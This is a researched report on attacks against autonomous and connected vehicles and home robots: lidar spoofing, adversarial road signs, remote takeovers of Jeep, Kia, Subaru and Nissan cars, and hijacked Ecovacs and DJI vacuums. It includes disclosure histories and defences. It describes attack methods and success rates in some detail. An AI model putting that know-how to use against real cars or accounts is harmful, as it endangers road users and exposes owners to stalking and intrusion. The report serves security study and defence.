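In all these physical tests the lidar stood still. Keeping a laser aimed at a small sensor on the roof of a moving car is much harder, and earlier attempts had not exceeded 5 km/h or a range of about 15 metres. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues raised those limits to 60 km/h and about 110 metres.

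On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while the researchers used roadside equipment to track the lidar and try to hide the pedestrian from it. They ran the test four times at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. They tested two newer lidars, one that randomises its timing and one that codes its pulses, each with its own detector.

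The results at 60 km/h show how often the attack hid the pedestrian and how often each detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised timing: hidden by attack | Randomised timing: found without attack | Coded pulses: hidden by attack | Coded pulses: found without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
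| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. With the timing-randomised lidar, the pedestrian stayed hidden almost continuously while the car closed from 70 metres to 20 metres, which takes three seconds at that speed. A car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres would probably not stop in time. The attack was no less reliable at higher speeds, so a car's motion offers much less protection than the earlier, slower tests suggested.

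The pulse-coded lidar appears to have resisted the attack better at close range, but its results are harder to interpret because the detector found the pedestrian only about half the time between 20 and 30 metres even without an attack. The attack's 50% success rate at that distance is weak evidence that it had any effect. At 50 metres and beyond, where the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack, the attack hid the pedestrian every time.

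The team also attacked a small development vehicle running Autoware, another open-source self-driving system. The vehicle carried an older lidar and found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. When the attack hid the inflatable, the vehicle hit it at up to 5 km/h. In another trial, the researchers placed a false wall in front of the vehicle as it travelled at 15 km/h. It stopped and didn't move again while the attack lasted.

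These trials provide good evidence that the attack works on lidars on public sale, but they did not combine high speed with self-driving software. A person drove the 60 km/h car, and the self-driving vehicle moved at walking or cycling pace. The researchers think the attack could very likely cause a crash at high speed, but their test site was not suitable for trying it. They also could not establish whether the attack would work on a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own protections. Waymo, for example, uses lidars that are not sold to the public. Before publishing, the team informed companies that use lidar in highly automated cars.

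### Altered signs and cars on sale

Many ordinary cars now read road signs with a camera and display them to the driver. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful attack on a commercial system of this kind under real driving conditions. Later papers reported high success rates on research models, but hardly any tested their signs on a car, and those that did used only one car.

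In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars of recent model years from popular US brands. Two could read stop signs, three could read speed limits, and one car could read both. The researchers recreated three published methods for hiding signs and designed stickers with each method using two research models. They tried each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and research model three times.

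In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car read the sign correctly every time. In the other two, both on the same car, the attack hid a stop sign in all three attempts. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested stickers made for one research model on another. One of the methods had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this study.

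Part of the explanation is that attackers usually can't inspect a commercial car's software, so they have to design a sticker for a public model and hope that it also fools the car's model. Such stickers sometimes transfer because networks trained on similar images can share weaknesses, but a manufacturer may have used different images, a different design or extra processing. The two successes show that a commercial system can also be easier to fool than a research model. One of the methods that worked every time on that car had transferred between research models in fewer than 20% of tests.

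The study tested the cars only at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. The slow speed probably helped the cars, because it gave them many more chances to read each sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The researchers also judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, so the results don't show how a self-driving car would have behaved.

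### How a car remembers signs

Wang and colleagues found another possible explanation when they showed a sign to a stationary car for as little as one second and then covered it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only after driving past the place where it had been.

This memory makes a sign harder to hide. A sticker has to work at every moment when the car might read the sign, because one correct reading is enough. Suppose the approach gives the car m separate chances to read it, and the sticker succeeds with probability hᵢ at chance i. If the chances are independent, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is the product

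P(hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

A false sign benefits from the same memory, because the car needs to accept it only once. If the probability of acceptance at chance i is aᵢ, then

P(false sign accepted) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

If an attack has five independent chances to fool the car, each with a 50% probability of success, a sticker meant to hide a real sign succeeds only about 3% of the time because it must work on all five. A false sign succeeds about 97% of the time because it needs to work only once. The usual success rate, averaged over all camera images, would be 50% for both attacks.

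Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to outdoor measurements of sticker attacks on six research models. When they took memory into account, the average success rate fell from 39% to 13%, much closer to the result on real cars. Even when the attacker had full access to the model, one method's success rate fell from 57% to 7%.

Memory can't explain all the failures. The car that missed stop signs had this memory. The only car without it could also detect stop signs, and none of the stickers worked on it. The researchers call memory a potential major factor, but with only four cars, they couldn't separate its effect from those of other differences between the systems.

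The real-car tests also covered only attacks that hide signs. The formulas predict the opposite result for false signs. The researchers calculated that one method's false-sign poster would succeed 64% of the time on research models it had not been designed for, compared with 12% for the same method's hiding sticker. The low success rate on commercial cars is therefore not evidence that they would reject a false sign.

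### From a false detection to the brakes

A false reading has to pass through several more programs before it can cause a crash. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers to trace how such errors spread. Their findings make it possible to follow a single false detection through these programs, such as when a roadside laser makes a self-driving car detect a non-existent car ahead on an empty road.

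The false car must first resemble a real one closely enough for the detector to register it. A nearby object produces many closely spaced lidar points, which are hard to imitate, and Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar. But a more distant object may not make the self-driving car brake at once.

Software then combines the lidar's readings with those from cameras and perhaps radar, a step called sensor fusion. The camera images show an empty road, so the software discards the false car if it requires the sensors to agree, but keeps it if it gives more weight to the lidar.

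A tracking program then links detections from one scan to the next and estimates each object's speed. It usually ignores an object that appears only once, so the attacker has to keep the false car in a plausible place over several scans. If the attack has a 90% chance of working on each scan, independently of the others, it has a 59% chance of working on five in a row. But the tracker allows for short gaps, so once it has accepted the false car, it may keep tracking the car through a failed scan.

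A prediction program estimates where the tracked object will go. It can magnify a small mistake in the object's position or speed into a predicted collision several seconds ahead. Practical systems have some protection against this. Apollo smooths each object's path before making a prediction, and may make none for an object that is barely moving. One published attack made a research system predict that a parked car would pull out, but Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have made a prediction for a parked car.

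Finally, the false car has to appear close enough and sufficiently in the way for the planner to brake. Even then, the result may be only a needless stop, though this can cause a crash if, for example, the driver behind is following too closely.

The tracker makes it harder to hide an object. It continues to track a real car for a short time after the detector loses it, so the attack has to last longer than that. In simulations by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, the attack on the pulse-coded lidar hid the car from a detector in up to 32% of cases but caused no collisions. The researchers think it removed too few points to defeat the tracker.

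Many papers test only the detector, so they do not measure these later effects. The review includes 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, but researchers had tested only four of them on a system that combined sensors. The review excludes driving systems in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Such a system may have no separate tracker or fusion program to catch the error, so its resistance has to be tested directly.

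### Changing the timing and pattern of laser pulses

Randomised timing makes it hard to create a false object because the attacker can't predict when the lidar will fire. A timing error of Δt moves a false point by c × Δt / 2, where c is the speed of light. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured five lidars with this feature and found that the typical displacement ranged from 1.5 metres to 110 metres. At the upper end, the points meant to form a false car would be scattered along the road.

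In the team's calculations, false cars succeeded 80% to 100% of the time without randomisation, depending on the detector's design. With randomisation, the average success rate fell to between 16% and 34%. But the effect depended heavily on the data used to train the detector. When the team trained one detector design on five collections of driving data, false cars still succeeded at least 90% of the time against two of the resulting versions.

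Those two detectors could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This helps them detect real cars that are mostly hidden, and it also made them harder to fool by removing points. But it means they readily detect a false car made of scattered points. Tuning a detector to miss fewer real cars may therefore make it more vulnerable to false ones.

Pulse coding, by contrast, works better against hiding attacks than against false cars. The lidar sends a recognisable pattern, such as a pair of pulses with a particular gap, and ignores echoes that don't match. The codes are simple enough for random pulses to match them occasionally, and about 100 false points got through on the model tested. This was enough for many detectors to report a false car, so coding reduced the success of those attacks by only 3% on average. But 100 points are a small part of a real car's outline, so coding reduced the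 success of hiding attacks by 63%.

The 2025 trials weakened that result. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues developed an attack that uses some knowledge of how the lidar scans. It removed at least 96% of the points in the target area on two pulse-coded lidars. In an outdoor test with both vehicles stationary, it hid a real car from one of these lidars 98% of the time over 15 seconds. A third model's code was so simple that the older attack defeated it.

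A more complex code would be harder to match but would need more pulses. Eye-safety limits cap the laser's total power, so if a lidar uses N pulses for each measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power. This cuts the range to roughly 1/√N of the original, so a four-pulse code would halve it. Randomised timing avoids this loss of range, and the researchers recommend that all future lidars include it.

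### Comparing sensors and checking over time

Zhang and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which sensor fusion made systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor. They also describe two ways researchers have defeated sensor fusion. One used a physical object that both the camera and the lidar failed to detect. The other attacked only the lidar but placed the false object where the lidar's reading dominated the combined result.

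Designers who use sensor fusion must also decide how the car responds when its sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can easily stop it with a false one, but if it brakes only when two sensors agree, it may hit a real obstacle that an attacker has hidden from one of them. Weather and dirt also make sensors disagree, so the car can't treat every conflict as an attack.

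Consistency checks test whether readings are physically plausible. A real car, for example, blocks the laser from reaching the road behind it and moves smoothly from one scan to the next. Some of these checks depend on the false object being crude, but Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues showed that false objects on the VLP-16 are not always crude. Others depend on movement. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) notes that one such method may work poorly when an object is stationary or barely moving, as a false parked car would appear to be.

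*ATLAS* (2026) tests these methods on a larger scale, using more than 460,000 lidar scans based on recorded drives, with simulated attacks that add or remove objects. It tests detectors that combine several scans, and varies when an attack starts and how it builds up. It can show which detectors cope best under the same conditions, but the attacks are only as realistic as the measurements behind them.

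Detecting an attack on the lidar may be easier than recovering what the attack has hidden. The pulses used to hide objects leave a distinctive scatter of random points, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think software should be able to recognise. A journal version of their work, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers detection as well as the attacks. The researchers suggest that a car slow down when it detects an attack, but consider safe recovery in general unsolved.

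### Malicious incidents

A single search of news coverage in late 2026 found no case of anyone maliciously spoofing a self-driving car's lidar or altering a road sign to mislead such a car, but it may have missed cases.

The closest case found involved real traffic cones. In Denver, a man has trapped Waymo taxis and thrown eggs at them more than 30 times, according to Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that he stops his car in front of a taxi and then surrounds the taxi with cones, which it treats as marking an area it must not enter. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had occurred because there was no damage, though it was still collecting evidence.

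Stopping a self-driving taxi with cones is deliberate interference, but it isn't spoofing, because the sensors correctly detect real objects. Randomised pulses, sensor fusion and consistency checks would all confirm that the cones are real. To drive on, the taxi would need to recognise that nobody with authority had put the cones there, or a person would need to move them.

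## Remote takeover of connected cars since the 2015 Jeep demonstration

To take over a car, an attacker has to get commands to its engine, brakes, steering or locks, whereas someone who surrounds a robotaxi with cones can only stop it. Remote takeover became easier once carmakers began building mobile connections into cars to carry navigation data, software updates and commands from the owner's phone. In July 2015 two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, used such a connection to stop a Jeep Cherokee on a St. Louis highway while a journalist was driving it.

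### How a radio could reach the brakes

A car contains dozens of small computers, each controlling a part such as the brakes, the power steering or the door locks. They exchange short messages over shared wiring called a controller area network (CAN) bus. In the basic design, a message includes no proof of who sent it. When the steering computer receives a command to turn the wheel, it can't determine from the message alone whether the command came from the parking assistant or an intruder.

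Researchers at two American universities showed in 2010 that false messages on this wiring could stop a car's engine and affect its brakes. Critics objected that an attacker would need to be inside the car, and could do the same harm by cutting a cable. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, recount that researchers at the same universities then got in remotely, but did not name the car or explain the attack in detail. Miller and Valasek then controlled a Ford and a Toyota by plugging into them. Toyota replied that the industry aimed to prevent wireless attacks from outside the vehicle.

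The pair chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee after comparing the designs of many models. Its radio, which also handled navigation and phone calls, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses. One bus served mostly comfort features such as heated seats, and the other served the brakes, steering and transmission. The Jeep also had driver aids that let software move the car. A parking assistant, for example, needs a steering motor that responds to messages, and an intruder could send those messages too.

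Two weaknesses let attackers reach the brakes over the internet. The first was in the radio, which accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it over the mobile network. FCA US (2015), the Jeep's maker, told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that a communications port had been open by accident and that the radio's firewall admitted outside devices by default.

The second weakness was in a chip between the radio's main computer and the CAN buses. This chip prevented the main computer from sending control messages directly, but it accepted new software without checking who had written it, so the researchers replaced its program with their own. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, Miller (2019) doubts that they would have gone on to attack the car's controls if the chip had made that check.

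### The test on the highway

The driver was Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired*, who had agreed to let the researchers attack the car. From miles away they turned on the air vents, the wipers and loud music that Greenberg couldn't turn down. Then they cut the car's drive, and it came to a stop as trucks sped past. Greenberg told PBS News Hour that the researchers had not told him their plans, and that none of them knew the road would have no shoulder at that point. Nobody was hurt, though Greenberg conceded that a closed course might have been better.

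The researchers could also operate the locks, and they disabled the brakes as Greenberg was parking in front of a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was reversing below a certain speed.

This limit came partly from the Jeep's design. On the Toyota, false messages telling the car to brake had worked because they outnumbered the genuine ones. When the Jeep's brake computer received contradictory messages, it switched off collision prevention and ignored the command. The parking assistant also shut down when messages conflicted. The researchers could get around this by first silencing the computer that sent the genuine messages, but the car allowed that only at low speed.

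Miller later wrote that he and Valasek had controlled steering and braking "at speed". He was referring to further research that went beyond the 2015 paper, in which they plugged a laptop into the car. The 2015 demonstration shows that an attacker could have stopped an unmodified Jeep in fast traffic from a great distance, but not that the attacker could have steered it into another car on a highway.

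### The network fix and the recall

FCA US had known of a potential flaw for 18 months before it released a software update for older cars on 16 July 2015, five days before *Wired* published its article. An outside firm hired to test the radio's security had found it in January 2014, and cars with an improved radio began leaving the factory in July 2014. Miller and Valasek had been sending the company their own findings since October 2014, and in May 2015 they warned it that the flaw could be reached over the mobile network.

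To install the update, an owner had to load it from a USB drive or visit a dealer. The mobile network, Sprint, could act much faster and without the owners' involvement. It blocked traffic to the open port in one market on 22 July and nationwide the next day. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the block left only a risk within about 30 metres, for the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot.

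NHTSA asked for a recall on the day the article appeared, and FCA US announced one within three days. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, although the researchers estimated that hundreds of thousands were vulnerable. FCA US maintained that the flaw was not a "defect" in the legal sense and wrote that exploiting it had required physical access to a vehicle. The researchers needed their own Jeep to develop the attack, but they didn't need physical access to the car they attacked.

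FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows how long it takes to repair cars one at a time. The company had dealt with 38% of them by October 2015, 80% by July 2016 and 98.6% by July 2017. Sprint's block had protected nearly all of them from long-range attack within days. The block worked because the attack had to pass through a network that one company controlled, so a mobile operator can't stop an attack over Bluetooth the same way.

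NHTSA then looked for signs that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. Its investigators found 30 complaints or reports of suspected hacking, according to *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, including 26 that owners or dealers filed after the article came out. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, but three described engine stalls and one described sudden acceleration. The investigators could not confirm hacking in any of them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Miller reports that the attack left almost no forensic evidence. The pair attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times without it ever alerting the manufacturer.

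The regulator also checked radios that Harman, which supplied the Jeep's radio, had sold to other carmakers. Hackett (2016) reports that Audi and Bentley had divided their cars' internal networks into separate zones and added other layers of protection, and that the investigation found no reason to suspect the same flaws. The danger in the Jeep came as much from how the radio was connected to the rest of the car as from the radio's software.

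### Commands sent through owners' accounts

Many cars now accept commands from a phone app through the manufacturer's servers. An attacker who can make those servers send a command doesn't need to break into the car, because the car receives a genuine command from its manufacturer.

In June 2024 a group of researchers found that they could take control of Kias' remote functions using only a licence plate. Curry's *Hacking Kia* reports that this took about 30 seconds and worked whether or not the owner had an active subscription. The group could locate the car, lock or unlock it, start or stop it, and sound the horn, and on some models they could access a camera. They could also get the owner's name, phone number, email and home address from the servers, and add themselves as a hidden second user without the owner receiving any notice.

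Newer Kias were more exposed because they had more remote functions. Nearly all the models from 2022 to 2025 on Curry's list could be started remotely, whereas many from 2018 and 2019 had no remote functions. Starting an engine remotely doesn't usually let a thief drive away, since cars normally won't go into gear without the key present. But unlocking a car and knowing where it is parked would help a burglar or a stalker.

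The same kind of testing found no way in through Subaru's customer app, but in November 2024 Curry and a colleague, Shubham Shah, got into a website for Subaru employees by taking over an employee's account. Curry reports in *Hacking Subaru* that the site gave access to every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. The pair could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate a car, and download a year of its past locations, accurate to within five metres. The download for an Impreza that Curry had bought for a parent contained about 1,600 locations. To check that nothing else would block a takeover, they unlocked a friend's car with the friend's permission, and the friend received no alert.

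Curry argues that such systems are hard to secure because carmakers give ordinary staff very broad access. An employee in Texas can look up a customer in California as part of normal work, so an intruder using that employee's account may not stand out.

Both companies fixed the flaws on their servers, which protected every car at once. Subaru took less than a day. Kia took about two months to report a fix, after several reminders from the researchers. Curry writes that nobody had exploited either flaw maliciously, citing Kia itself for the claim about its cars. Carmakers are well placed to check because their servers log commands, but outsiders can't verify the result. Makers of household robots have had similar flaws in their servers.

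Neither flaw gave access to the brakes or steering. An attacker who gets in through an owner's or employee's account can normally send only the commands the carmaker has built into the service, and carmakers have had little reason to let customers steer from a phone. The risk grows if a carmaker adds a command that moves the car, such as one that brings it out of a parking space.

### Steering a Nissan Leaf

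In April 2025 the security firm PCAutomotive showed that an attack like the one on the Jeep was still possible, this time on a Nissan Leaf electric car made in 2020. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) describes how the firm's researchers entered through the entertainment system's Bluetooth connection, reached the car's internal network and then set up a lasting connection over the internet.

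From then on they could track the car and record conversations inside it from anywhere. They could also operate the doors, windows, mirrors, lights, wipers and horn, and turn the steering wheel even while the car was moving. The steering control went further than in the 2015 Jeep demonstration, but the list of functions doesn't include the brakes. SecurityWeek doesn't give the car's speed or how far the wheel turned, both of which affect how dangerous the attack would be.

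The attacker would have to come within Bluetooth range of each car once, so attacking thousands of Leafs would take far more effort than attacking thousands of Jeeps would have. This requirement does little to protect a particular person whom someone wants to follow or harm.

PCAutomotive first contacted Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed the findings in January 2024. The flaws now have eight CVE entries. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures, so owners can't tell from its statement whether their cars are safe.

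| Case | Where the attacker had to be | What the researchers controlled | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Anywhere in the United States | Drive, brakes, locks, wipers, radio; steering at low speed in reverse | Network block within days, then an update to each car |
| Kia, 2024 | Anywhere with internet access | Locks, starting, horn, lights, location; cameras on some models | Change to servers, about two months |
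| Subaru, 2024–25 | Anywhere with internet access | Locks, starting, current and past locations | Change to servers, within a day |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | In Bluetooth range first, then anywhere | Steering while moving, doors, windows, lights, wipers, microphone | Not disclosed |

The Jeep, Leaf, Kia and Subaru attacks were all demonstrations on production cars, and none of the sources reports a victim of a malicious attack. In the Jeep and the Leaf, the researchers reached the controls through the entertainment system, so separating the car's internal networks would have helped. Separation would not have protected Kia and Subaru owners, because their cars received valid commands.

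### Disclosures in 2026

In July 2026, DeGeurin reported a flaw affecting models from Honda, Toyota, Jeep and other brands (*2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*, 2026). A flaw shared by competing carmakers often comes from a common supplier or add-on, as with Harman's radios, and is harder to fix because no single carmaker is responsible for every affected car. Unlocking a door gives an attacker the physical access that some other attacks require, but not control of a moving car.

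Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes another case of server flaws that let outsiders open and start cars over the internet. The article attributes this access to passwords written into the software and a second login check that intruders could bypass. The carmakers have since fixed both problems.

These cases fit a 2026 study from the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports that more than a third of the flaws the study examined in connected cars came from outside apps, websites and cloud services. The university's announcement, *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* (Göteborgs universitet), says the weaknesses have moved from the car's computers to these services. "Moved" may be too strong, since just over a third would leave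 most of the flaws elsewhere. The figure also covers only known flaws, and examining a website costs researchers much less than buying and dismantling a car.

### What changes in a robotaxi

When Greenberg's Jeep lost power, a driver at the wheel could guide it to a stop and later restart it. A robotaxi passenger usually sits in the back, and some robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. The passenger may have a button that asks the car to pull over, but the button depends on the car's software, which an intruder might control. The Jeep responded to conflicting messages by switching off an automatic function, which is reasonable when a driver can take over. This would be less suitable for a car without a driver, which needs a way to stop safely by itself.

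Robotaxis also belong to fleets that share software and take orders from the same servers. A flaw like Subaru's could therefore affect all of a fleet's cars in a city at once. Attackers did something similar to taxis with human drivers in September 2022, when they placed false orders with Yandex Taxi that sent dozens of cars to the same avenue in Moscow and caused a traffic jam. The drivers could see that something was wrong and leave, whereas driverless cars would have needed someone at the company to notice. However, an operator that detects an attack can stop or update its whole fleet much faster than FCA US could reach 1.4 million owners.

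Attackers might also get in through remote assistance, in which human staff help robotaxis deal with confusing situations, such as a blocked road. Waymo, the largest American operator, describes its staff as advisers. They look at the car's camera images, answer queries from its software and may suggest a path, but the software can reject the suggestion and keeps control of the driving. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also says its staff give guidance and do not drive. Tesla, by contrast, advertised in 2024 for engineers to build systems for controlling its robotaxis and humanoid robots remotely.

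This difference in design affects what an intruder could do with a remote worker's account. If staff can only advise the car, the intruder might send it down the wrong street or keep it waiting, but it would still brake for a pedestrian. If staff can steer and accelerate, the intruder can too, unless the car has an independent safeguard like the automatic braking on Serve Robotics' delivery robots, which overrides the supervisor. The operators' descriptions cover what staff are supposed to be able to do, and only an independent test of the cars could show whether an intruder would face the same limits.

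An attacker might also disrupt traffic by cutting off or overloading the assistance service. Something similar happened by accident in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many first sent staff a request for confirmation. The company said the surge of requests caused delays, and cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion.

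No malicious takeover of a moving robotaxi appears to be on the public record. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA, so a takeover that caused a serious collision would be hard to conceal, but one that caused only a needless stop or a strange detour could easily be mistaken for a malfunction.

### UN Regulation No. 155

The main international rules on car security come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also sets vehicle standards for many countries outside Europe. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers carmakers' security management and the approval of their vehicles.

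A carmaker must first have a cyber security management system. The regulation, as quoted by the testing company UL, defines this as "a systematic risk-based approach" to organising processes and responsibilities. The carmaker has to show an approval authority how it identifies threats, tests its cars, watches for attacks after sale and responds to them. A certificate for the system lasts up to three years, and the carmaker must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

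The authority then approves each vehicle type, a design that may cover hundreds of thousands of cars. To get approval, the carmaker has to assess the risks to that design and show that it has dealt with them. *New 2024 cybersecurity regulations for vehicles*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, notes that the assessment must cover suppliers' parts, which would include a radio like Harman's. A companion regulation, No. 156, deals with software updates.

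In the European Union the rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Before July 2024, a carmaker could get a design approved without following the full process if it showed that it had developed the design too early to do so and had given security adequate attention. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks changes to vehicle rules, lists a 2022 amendment that clarified how this exception applied when a carmaker later extended an old approval. Cars already on the road didn't need new approval.

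The UN rules cover the EU, the UK and Japan, among other places, according to Automotive World. The United States doesn't recognise UN approvals and relies on its own safety standards, recalls and separate limits on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles.

Carmakers have withdrawn models, which is the clearest sign that the regulation has had an effect. AUTOCRYPT's *Cybersecurity Management System for UNECE Regulation 155* reports that Porsche stopped selling the petrol versions of its 718 Boxster and Cayman in certain countries because they didn't meet the requirements. AUTOCRYPT sells security services to carmakers, so it has an interest in showing that the rules are strict. But Porsche made the decision itself, which shows that some carmakers would rather drop an ageing model than pay to redesign it.

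The withdrawal of a model is evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show that attackers succeed less often against the cars still on sale. Showing that would require comparing approved cars with similar older ones, through either independent attempts to break into both or records of real attacks. Approval authorities don't generally publish their assessments, and the public record contains so few real attacks on driving controls that a fall in their number would be impossible to detect.

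The known cases provide little evidence of whether the regulation works. The Nissan Leaf that PCAutomotive tested and the Jeep were both built before the rules took effect. The Subaru flaw is more relevant because the employee website gave access to cars in Japan a few months after the rules were due to cover all new vehicles there. Some of those cars had presumably been approved under the rules, but approval did not prevent the flaw. Still, one failure doesn't show how many others the regulation has prevented, and the kind of preparation it requires may have helped Subaru fix the flaw quickly.

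Most security engineers in the British car industry expect cars to be more vulnerable to hacking within three years, according to McManus (2026) in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*.

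## Home robots commanded through their makers' servers

In May 2024, strangers took control of robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes, drove them around and shouted abuse at the owners through the speakers. These vacuums take orders through their manufacturer's servers, as the connected Kias and Subarus do, but only researchers are known to have exploited the carmakers' flaws.

### The Ecovacs vacuums

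The affected robots were all Deebot X2s, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, according to *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), the report by Australia's ABC News that made the cases public. One owner, Daniel Swenson, heard sounds from the robot's speaker, reset the password and restarted the machine. The sounds then resumed, now as a clear voice yelling slurs, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Swenson guessed that the voice was a teenager's.

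In Los Angeles, someone used a Deebot to chase the owner's dog around the house. Five days later, a robot in El Paso shouted racial slurs until its owner unplugged it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* notes that it is unclear how many robots were hijacked.

Ecovacs investigated at the end of May. In a statement quoted by the Deccan Herald, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained usernames and passwords by breaching its systems. It blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords leaked from other websites in case people have reused them. It also blocked the internet address the logins came from.

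A reused password can't be the whole explanation, because the video feed and the steering also required a four-digit PIN, as Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* points out. But two researchers had shown in 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN. The server and the robot accepted commands without it, so an attacker who could bypass the app's check didn't need to know the PIN.

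The attackers most likely used reused passwords to get into the owners' accounts, then exploited the PIN flaw to gain control of the cameras and motors. Ecovacs has confirmed only the first step. Swenson's experience does not fully fit this explanation, because a new password should have locked out an intruder who had only the old one, unless the server kept the intruder logged in. ABC News had earlier taken over an Ecovacs robot from nearby by Bluetooth, but that method is an unlikely cause because the affected cities are far apart.

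Ecovacs said it had fixed the PIN flaw, and it promised a further update for the X2 in November 2024. Dennis Giese, one of the two researchers, considered the fix insufficient, according to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*. Swenson complained that the company never mentioned the PIN problem and that its customer service at first refused to believe the story and kept asking for video.

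### One owner's login and 7,000 vacuums

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, wrote a program to drive a new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI, a Chinese company best known for its drones, makes the Romo. When Azdoufal connected his program to DJI's servers, nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded, Fortune (2026) reported. TechSpot puts the total at more than 10,000 devices, including DJI portable batteries that used the same servers.

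The program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. Given the serial number of a journalist's Romo, Azdoufal could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left and, from another country, produced an accurate floor plan of the home, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*. The servers also exposed the robots' live cameras, microphones and steering. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reports that Azdoufal tested the steering and the camera with a friend.

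The case is therefore a product demonstration on very few machines. The other vacuums sent messages to Azdoufal's program, which shows that the server didn't keep them apart, but doesn't show that he drove each one around its owner's home. An attacker could probably have steered many of them, since the server appears to have treated them all alike.

### Authentication without authorisation

The program used the access token of Azdoufal's own vacuum, so Azdoufal hadn't stolen or forged anything. An access token proves to the server that a request comes from a genuine customer. The server authenticated the token correctly, but it should then have checked which robots that customer was allowed to watch or command. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the server relaying messages between the robots and DJI had no such check.

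For a request from user u concerning robot m, the rule should have been

accept(u, m) = genuine(u) × permitted(u, m)

where each term on the right is 1 for yes and 0 for no. DJI's server in effect left out the second term. In a fleet of N robots, the full rule lets the owner of one robot reach one robot. Without the second term, the same owner can reach all N.

This is why a single error on a server can expose a whole fleet. Every robot comes with valid credentials, so an attacker who buys one can use its credentials to reach the others, without breaking into thousands of homes or stealing a password.

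DJI replied that its devices had always encrypted their communications. DroneXL notes that this was true, but that encryption protects messages only between the robot and the server. The server decrypted the messages and passed them to someone who had no right to see them. The Romo kept its stored maps on the robot instead of on DJI's servers. This protected the maps but not the live camera feed, which had to pass through the servers to reach the owner's phone.

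Independent testing before the disclosure did not prevent the flaw. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD found no security problems of medium or higher severity, and in 2025 certified that the Romo met a European standard for connected consumer products. DJI describes TÜV SÜD's attempt to break in as a test of the vacuum and its app, but the fault was in the servers behind them, which such a test might cover only in part.

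### What the AI assistant contributed

Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to study how DJI's app communicated with the servers. Makers rarely publish this information, so outsiders have to work it out by examining the app and its traffic, which can be slow and tedious. Claude Code didn't create the security flaw in DJI's server, and Azdoufal wasn't looking for one.

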